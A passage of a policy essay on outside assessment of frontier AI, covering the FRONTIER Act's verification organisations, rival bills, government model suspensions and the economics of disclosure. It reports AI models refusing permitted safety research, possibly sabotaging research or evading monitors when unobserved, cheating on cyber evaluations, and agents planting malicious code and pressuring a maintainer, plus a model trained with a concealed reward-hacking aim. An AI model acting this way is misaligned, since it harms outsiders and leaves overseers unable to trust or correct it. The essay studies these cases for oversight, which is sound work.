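One way to decide who is fit to do this work is a *regulatory market*, an idea developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a tolerable level of risk, and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these organisations but may choose which. The organisations compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

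Fathom (2026), an American nonprofit, promotes a version of this idea for AI. It calls the licensed bodies *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so a law should set the goal and leave the tests to organisations that can revise them. This would partly solve a problem with rules that set a measurable result, because Congress would not have to choose the measurement. But the verifier would still have to choose one, and the government would have to decide whether it was adequate.

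The bill closest to Fathom's model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced its introduction on 23 July. Its two lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The duties it would impose depend on a developer's size:

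- Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer also needs a published safety framework and an annual independent audit of whether it follows that framework. To count as large, a company must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
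- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO.

*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts the number of very large developers at roughly five.

The annual auditor checks whether a company kept to its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The IVO, by contrast, must judge whether the framework, the company's management and its protections are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The assessment covers models that a company uses only internally.

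An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not negotiate changes before the government saw them. The company would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether it thinks the plan is enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to issue another report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

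To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods current. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

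### The competing legal forms

Other proposals use outside assessors differently, and they disagree most about who should vouch for the assessors and who can stop a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it in October. The draft would require third-party evaluations for catastrophic risk but no licences, and evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. Hashim also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators. The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and AI systems that escape containment.

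Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to revise the wording on state laws and suggesting that later proposals would deal with other problems. Amodei's 30 November outline, which would let the government block models, is noticeably stronger than the leaked draft.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards direct government control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a licensing system for models, under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced one. This changes the importance of an outside assessment, because one that raises doubts can hold a model back. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company may release a model unless the government steps in, so a missed danger reaches the public by default.

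The bills also treat state laws differently now. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws in place. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

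| Proposal | Who vouches for the assessors | Who can stop a model | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Department licenses IVOs for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | Bars new state duties in three areas | Introduced, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Full text not public by 29 November | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive | Proposed revision, not law |
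| MONITOR Act | Government itself approves each advanced model | Government, by refusing approval | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced, not law |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators certify themselves | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Discussion draft, not law |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. The voluntary White House accord may therefore bring outside auditors into American companies before any of these bills does.

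The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The exception for a failed search is practical while there are few evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them can remove the outside check. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the Code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover only in part.

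### How would anyone recognise a good verifier?

A licence is useful only if the government can tell a good verifier from a bad one. In most licensed trades it can look at results. For example, a lift inspector whose lifts keep failing will soon attract attention. But AI verifiers are supposed to prevent rare disasters, using tests whose value is still uncertain, so the government may learn very little from their results about how good they are.

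Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose that a company with a good verifier has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a company with a bad verifier has a 5% chance. Each verifier has two clients for five years, which makes ten company-years. The chance of a clean record is

good verifier: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

bad verifier: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The bad verifier will probably have a perfect record. If a regulator began by thinking that a verifier was equally likely to be good or bad, ten clean company-years would raise its confidence that the verifier was good only from 50% to about 60%. Reaching 95% would take about 71 clean company-years, or more than 35 years for a verifier with two clients. Even this is optimistic, because it ignores differences between clients, which could make a bad verifier with careful clients look better than a good one with reckless clients.

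Competition may then favour verifiers that charge less and cause less trouble, because companies can compare them on those points but can't tell which is best. Hashim cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences are meant to prevent this, but they require the government to judge the verifiers' methods in advance. Supporters of private assessment often argue that the government lacks the expertise to assess AI companies. If so, it may also struggle to assess the verifiers.

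The office that would do this looks weak as drafted. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the Under Secretary's duties, which include writing the rules for licences, conflicts of interest and what every assessment must contain. The main rules are due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July version gives the office no money and its head no fixed term.

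Supporters of licensing reply that a regulator can judge the quality of a verifier's work without waiting for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the United States set up to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Its inspectors could check whether an auditor repeated the company's tests or accepted a convenient explanation for an odd result. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to see whether it reproduced an earlier finding. Judging work is often easier than doing it, so the regulator would need fewer experts than if it examined every developer itself.

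A regulator could also test verifiers directly by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. This would expose incompetent applicants fairly cheaply. However, it would measure how well applicants find the kinds of flaw the regulator thought to plant, which is a useful but imperfect guide to how well they would find unknown ones.

Near misses offer more evidence than disasters because they happen more often. If they were ten times as common as disasters in the example above, the chance of a clean record over ten company-years would be about 35% with the good verifier and 0.1% with the bad one, so a regulator could usually tell them apart. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report some events that have done no harm, such as losing control of a model. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that reported escapes can fall either because a company has trained its model not to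 escape or because it has inadvertently trained it to escape only when nobody is watching. A falling count is good news only if the monitoring can rule out the second possibility.

The bill's penalties for poor verifiers exclude problems that an IVO had already identified. This exception gives an IVO a reason to look hard, but it might also encourage it to list every weakness it can think of, which would make its reports less useful. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, but this much would leave the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to careless work.

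The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but it stresses that it is still hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a worthwhile scheme should address the most consequential ways that harm comes about, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than it protects AI companies. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT reports that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

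The FRONTIER Act may have a similar problem with unknown risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers only certain routes to that harm, such as help with weapons or a model evading control. A verifier must respond when new information or an unexpected ability undermines its earlier findings, but it has no clear duty to look for dangers that nobody has foreseen, and it could meet all of the bill's requirements without doing so.

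## The case for testing by public bodies

A government that licenses private verifiers still needs experts who can judge their work. Supporters of public testing would have those experts examine AI systems directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

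The wider case for public testing is that a state has powers a private assessor lacks, such as compelling access. A private assessor sees only what its contract allows, and a developer that dislikes the terms can look for another assessor. A legislature can give a public body the right to demand a model and related records, with penalties for refusal. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations complained that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, but didn't specify who should carry out the audits.

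A public body can also use classified knowledge. Whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a cyberattack is dangerous depends partly on what attackers already know and where they get stuck. Governments keep much of this information secret, but testers with security clearance can use it to judge the model's answers.

When testing reveals a risk, governments can restrict the model, and they can also prepare for the risk. If testers learn that a model can break into a common kind of software, officials can help hospitals and banks repair that software before criminals get a similar tool.

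Public testers also answer, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies should not decide what risks society takes. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, although an election is an imprecise way to correct a testing office.

A public body could have these powers, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks the main ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI can't compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. If a company refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

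### A British test of Claude Opus 4.5

AISI therefore depends on companies' cooperation. By September 2025, AISI was describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing voluntary collaboration. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that came out of this collaboration and began before the model's release.

The testers wanted to know whether a model used as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. Such sabotage could weaken the protections on later models, and the company might mistake the poor results for bad luck.

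The team compared a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 with two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and with OpenAI's GPT-5. The team had a modest form of grey-box access to the three Anthropic models because it could read their full written reasoning, but it could not read GPT-5's. For one comparison the snapshot was unavailable, so it used the final Opus 4.5 instead.

The test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. The testing model plays the user and makes up the computer system's responses. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach if the other model refuses to cooperate or suspects a test. The team used Sonnet 4.5 as the testing model, so an Anthropic model helped test Anthropic's models, including itself.

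The basic version of Petri often produced unrealistic scenes, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses. The team built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as the company might use it internally. They worked out its tools and usual behaviour by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic.

Each scenario combined four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to protect itself, or simply better at maths;
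- the task, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor for live traffic;
- whether the research would change the model under test or a different one;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

The team picked some of the purposes after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 behaved, so some exploratory search shaped the more formal test.

Another AI model then searched the transcripts for sabotage, and the researchers read a sample of those it flagged. All were false alarms, and the researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models.

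It did find that the Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, for instance when the research would reduce models' autonomy. The test itself caused some of these refusals, because the testing model had instructions to look for misalignment and sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a task about improving maths performance into one about training a model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, which the models sometimes refused to do. The team rewrote the instructions for these scenarios.

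Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested, so the team also measured how well models could recognise a test. It took records of its own staff using Claude Code, ran the same kinds of task through the imitation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Across all the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were roughly double.

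AISI published a first account on 26 November 2025 and the detailed report in April 2026. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident it won't be noticed, and that they tested a limited set of scenarios and only one route to harm. They found no sabotage for Anthropic to correct. AISI could not require the company to change anything in response to the refusals.

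The test is good evidence that a public body can do skilled, partly exploratory work and publish it in enough detail for others to criticise. It is weaker evidence that a public body has to do this work, because the test needed no secret knowledge or legal compulsion, and a private assessor with the same access could have run it.

### The American arrangement

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. A year later, Congress had still not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made these agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

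On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order allows up to 30 days for the review, whereas an earlier draft had allowed up to 90. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this period comes before the company gives the model to "trusted partners", early users that the government helps to choose.

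The order applies to what it calls covered frontier models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains how a model qualifies. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models reach it. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

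The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the order creates a government measure of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any workable compulsory scheme would need.

### Whether a release now needs permission

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government found another way to stop a model. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

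Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios, as cited by Transformer, reported that officials had earlier tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release.

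Access to Anthropic's AI models returned after more than two weeks of talks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it openly as planned, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that Axios reported a "green light" for the broad launch on 8 July. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, cites a press report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

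The White House disputes this description. In July an official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). On 3 August another official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

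The reports are largely right about the summer of 2026. The government forced one company's models off the market and delayed another's, and each release went ahead once officials were satisfied. But these cases involved models with strong hacking abilities, so they do not show that every advanced model needs permission, and no statute requires it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory approval scheme that had no plausible basis in law. A company might still prefer not to sue. Bove notes that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reasons to settle its dispute with the government.

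### Legal forms that go further

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would embed government evaluators in AI companies, has one Republican backer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

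Government evaluators embedded in companies could examine internal models, which testing just before release does not cover. A commentator quoted by thezvi observed that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 slowed its release without slowing development, so the gap between public models and those inside the companies would grow. But if a company were in a dispute with the government, these government employees would be reading its internal messages.

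European law already provides for compulsory public testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information a company provides is not enough to show whether it complies. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses, and it can restrict or recall a model. The power to investigate systemic risks suits exploratory search fairly well, because the office does not have to suspect a breach first.

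American legislators have considered similar powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy testing programme that developers above a computing threshold would have to join before selling their models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that Trump thought existing powers were adequate.

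OpenAI has asked for compulsory government testing of its own products. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the day after the executive order, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models (thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*), but it could not block a release. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, in the same week that the government switched off Anthropic's own models, Anthropic published a plan modelled on the regulation of aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts OpenAI's proposal with this plan, under which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

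OpenAI's version would give the public information without giving officials a veto. Its success would depend on how well CAISI kept up with new releases. The Decoder suspects that the company also has a commercial motive, since compulsory tests favour large firms that can afford them and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

### Narrow aims and secret results

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and leaves out public concerns such as privacy. The June order is narrower still. WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports that the White House said it was not overseeing all new models. The order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that was good at deceiving its users but poor at hacking could fall outside the order. This is a serious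 gap, because a threshold for cyber ability does not help anyone notice risks that are not yet known.

Britain also narrowed its institute's remit in February 2025, when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name. But AISI has since published work on whether chatbots flatter their users, misinform voters or admit to being AI. Its security testing has also revealed other kinds of behaviour, and in July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A narrow remit limits what a public tester must look for, but a curious team with some freedom may still look further.

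Secrecy is partly justified. Publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help people who want to do harm, and developers could train models to pass it. These are reasons to hide the contents of a test, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding which kinds of model the rules cover, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision. All the terms of the American framework are private, including these.

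AISI has been more open, even about its own mistakes. During a routine cyber test in summer 2026, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the institute made this public. Tests like these can harm outsiders, and a tester that worked entirely in secret could have concealed the incident.

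### Political misuse

A government could also use a public tester with real power against companies it dislikes. This worry has some basis in Anthropic's experience. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

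When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told WHDH that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. The suspension came ten days later. The Center for American Progress imagines further abuses, such as giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The government could also secretly demand changes to a model's outputs.

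However, officials also held back GPT-5.6, and a source told Axios that they did so because of the model's abilities. Even the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Transformer found no formal test or agreed threshold behind the suspension, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive.

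Legislators could make abuse harder by separating the testers from the people who can stop a model. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave that decision to a federal court and, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would bar other departments and officials from suspending a model themselves. This protects companies well but may be slow in an emergency. The Center for American Progress would instead let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. That seems better suited to a fast-moving danger, provided the restriction actually expires.

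Political risk can also hinder the search, because a developer has less reason to show public testers an odd, unexplained result if officials might use it to halt sales. AISI's lack of power may help somewhat, since a company can share such a result with it without immediately putting a product at risk. A body that can both investigate and punish will need clear rules about what happens to preliminary findings.

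### When a pass looks like proof

Customers may also take a government test as a guarantee. In its defence of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities, but the company said someone probably would eventually. Customers who remembered only that two governments had tested the model might have felt safer than that statement justified. The US government evidently did not treat its own tests as a guarantee, since it suspended the model within days of its launch.

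A public tester can limit the confusion by publishing what it tried, which version it tested and what it could not rule out, as AISI did with Opus 4.5. This is harder under a licensing system, because people easily mistake permission to sell a product for a finding that it is safe. Liability can help preserve that distinction. OpenAI's blueprint would hold developers liable for severe harms and give them no blanket protection from lawsuits, although the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint leaves others to set the working standard. Under such a rule, a company that passed a government test would still have a financial reason to look for risks the testers missed.

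## What outsiders can learn about a developer's system

A developer knows things about its AI system that outsiders do not, which economists call *information asymmetry*. But nobody, including the developer, knows everything about the system. An assessor with access to the company's test logs and engineers can learn what the company knows, but not what it has missed. During the eleven months when Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms, an assessor could have read every internal risk document without learning of the gap, because the people who wrote them did not know about it.

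An outsider needs access to find what the developer has missed, but also has to search for it. METR has published two examples of such searches. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises turned up several new vulnerabilities.

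Economists have studied both whether a company will reveal what it knows and whether it will choose to find out more.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Take a developer that has tested its system and knows whether it is safe. Customers would pay 100 for the system if they knew it was safe and 20 if they knew it was flawed. They also know that 80% of such systems are safe. With no other information, they would pay

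0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why this developer can't expect to stay silent and still be paid 84. If customers paid silent developers 84, every developer with a safe system would publish its results to get 100. Only developers with flawed systems would then stay silent, and customers would realize this and pay them only 20. When there are many grades of quality, the best firms disclose first, which lowers the average quality of the silent ones. The next best firms then have a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst are silent.

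The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If customers know that a developer has an exact figure, but the developer tells them only that the figure is below some limit, they should assume the figure is just below that limit.

This argument holds only if the developer can prove a good result cheaply, cannot forge one, and has no other reason for silence. Customers must also be sure that the developer has a result to disclose, a condition that Ronald Dye dropped in 1985.

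Suppose that only half of all developers have tested their systems, and customers can't tell which half. Of every 100 developers, 50 have no results. Of the 50 that do, 40 find that their system is safe and say so, while 10 find a flaw and keep quiet. The average value of the 60 silent developers' systems is

(50 × 84 + 10 × 20) ÷ 60 ≈ 73

A developer that has found a flaw can therefore get 73 instead of 20 by staying silent, as developers that never tested do. Those untested developers get 73 instead of 84, although they have no findings to hide. If 90% of developers tested, silent developers would get only about 43, so hiding a flaw becomes less profitable as testing becomes more common.

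AI is closer to Dye's case. When a company publishes nothing about whether its model would sabotage research, for example, outsiders usually can't tell whether the company found something worrying or never ran the test.

### When a firm would rather not know

Requiring developers to publish their test results gives outsiders access to results that already exist, but it can discourage new tests. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985), and later Steven Shavell (1994), studied firms that know the disclosure rules when they decide whether to test.

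Suppose the test in our example costs 5, the law requires developers to publish any result, and customers believe a developer that says it hasn't tested. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting 20. That averages 84, or 79 after paying for the test, while a developer that doesn't test gets 84. However cheap the test is, it doesn't raise the developer's average income, so the developer doesn't run it, and its customers have a one-in-five chance of buying a flawed system.

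Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and customers are so distrustful of silence that they pay only 20 for a system whose developer discloses nothing. A developer that doesn't test gets 20, while one that tests still gets 79 on average. Testing is now more profitable than not testing, and would be at any cost below 64.

In general, if customers will pay *s* for a silent developer's system, a test under voluntary disclosure gains the developer

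0.8 × (100 − *s*) − cost of the test

If customers fully trust a developer that stays silent, they pay 84, and testing gains the developer 12.8 minus the cost of the test. So a test that costs less than 12.8 is worth running whatever customers believe. Developers will run a test that costs 30 if customers assume that developers test, because customers then suspect a silent developer of hiding something. If customers assume that nobody tests, silence doesn't raise suspicion, and developers don't run the test.

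The example makes strong assumptions: the test is perfect, customers know the odds, nobody can fake a result, and the developer can't use the result to improve the system. If the developer could repair a flaw for 10, testing would gain it 14 minus the cost of the test, even under compulsory disclosure, because it could sell a repaired system instead of a flawed one. The assumption that fits AI worst is that customers care about the flaw. A business that wants help with its accounts may not care much whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, so it may not pay less for a model whose developer doesn't disclose a test result.

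A developer with a legal duty to test can't choose to stay ignorant. It must pay for the test whether or not it has to publish the result, so a disclosure rule doesn't discourage it from testing. Coglianese and Lazer reached a similar conclusion about hazards in factories. But the law would have to define what counts as a test. For cars, the law can require a crash into a barrier at 56 km/h. A developer required to search for unknown failures could comply with a poor search, and only someone who can examine the work would know.

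### What deeper access finds

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, and an assessor who sees only outputs often can't test the model separately from the filters around it. The assessor may therefore attribute safe behaviour to the model when it comes from a filter that somebody could remove. Assessors who find a failure can also tell the developer little about its cause. The argument draws on many earlier technical studies, but few of them compared whole audits.

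Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a secret aim, which was to get high scores from *reward models*, including by exploiting their flaws. Reward models are programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training.

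To create the model, the researchers invented 52 flaws and described them in made-up documents, which they added to the training data. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. One was a bias towards chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its aim.

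Four teams who did not know about the model's hidden aim had three days to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover it.

This is good evidence that access helps, but four teams is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. The training data also included documents that explicitly described the flaws, and a real developer's data will rarely be so helpful.

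Later studies have used AI investigators in similar games. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent found the same hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. The investigator did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of prompts, although tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped. Neither study repeated the comparison between human teams, but together they suggest that the value of deeper access depends on how well the assessor can use it.

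In all of these games, someone had planted the problem. The investigators did not know what they were looking for, so the games imitate exploratory search fairly well. But a flaw that developed by accident might leave less evidence, and no organiser could confirm that an investigator had found it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. A large speed-up could lead to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Dangerous abilities might then appear before anyone had prepared for them.

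Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared test scores for its internal models, along with figures on training efficiency, computing power and staff numbers. METR also saw internal surveys and records of how much code people had written. It held about 15 interviews with important staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met the assessors frequently and did a lot of analysis for them.

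Anthropic shared more information than METR had expected, though it withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. METR had a great deal of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access but no white-box access, so it was better placed to answer a question about the company's research than to search for flaws in a model.

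Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

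Internal data showed that Anthropic's faster progress continued across three models it had finished training since July but had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the faster progress to a single jump when the Mythos model arrived.

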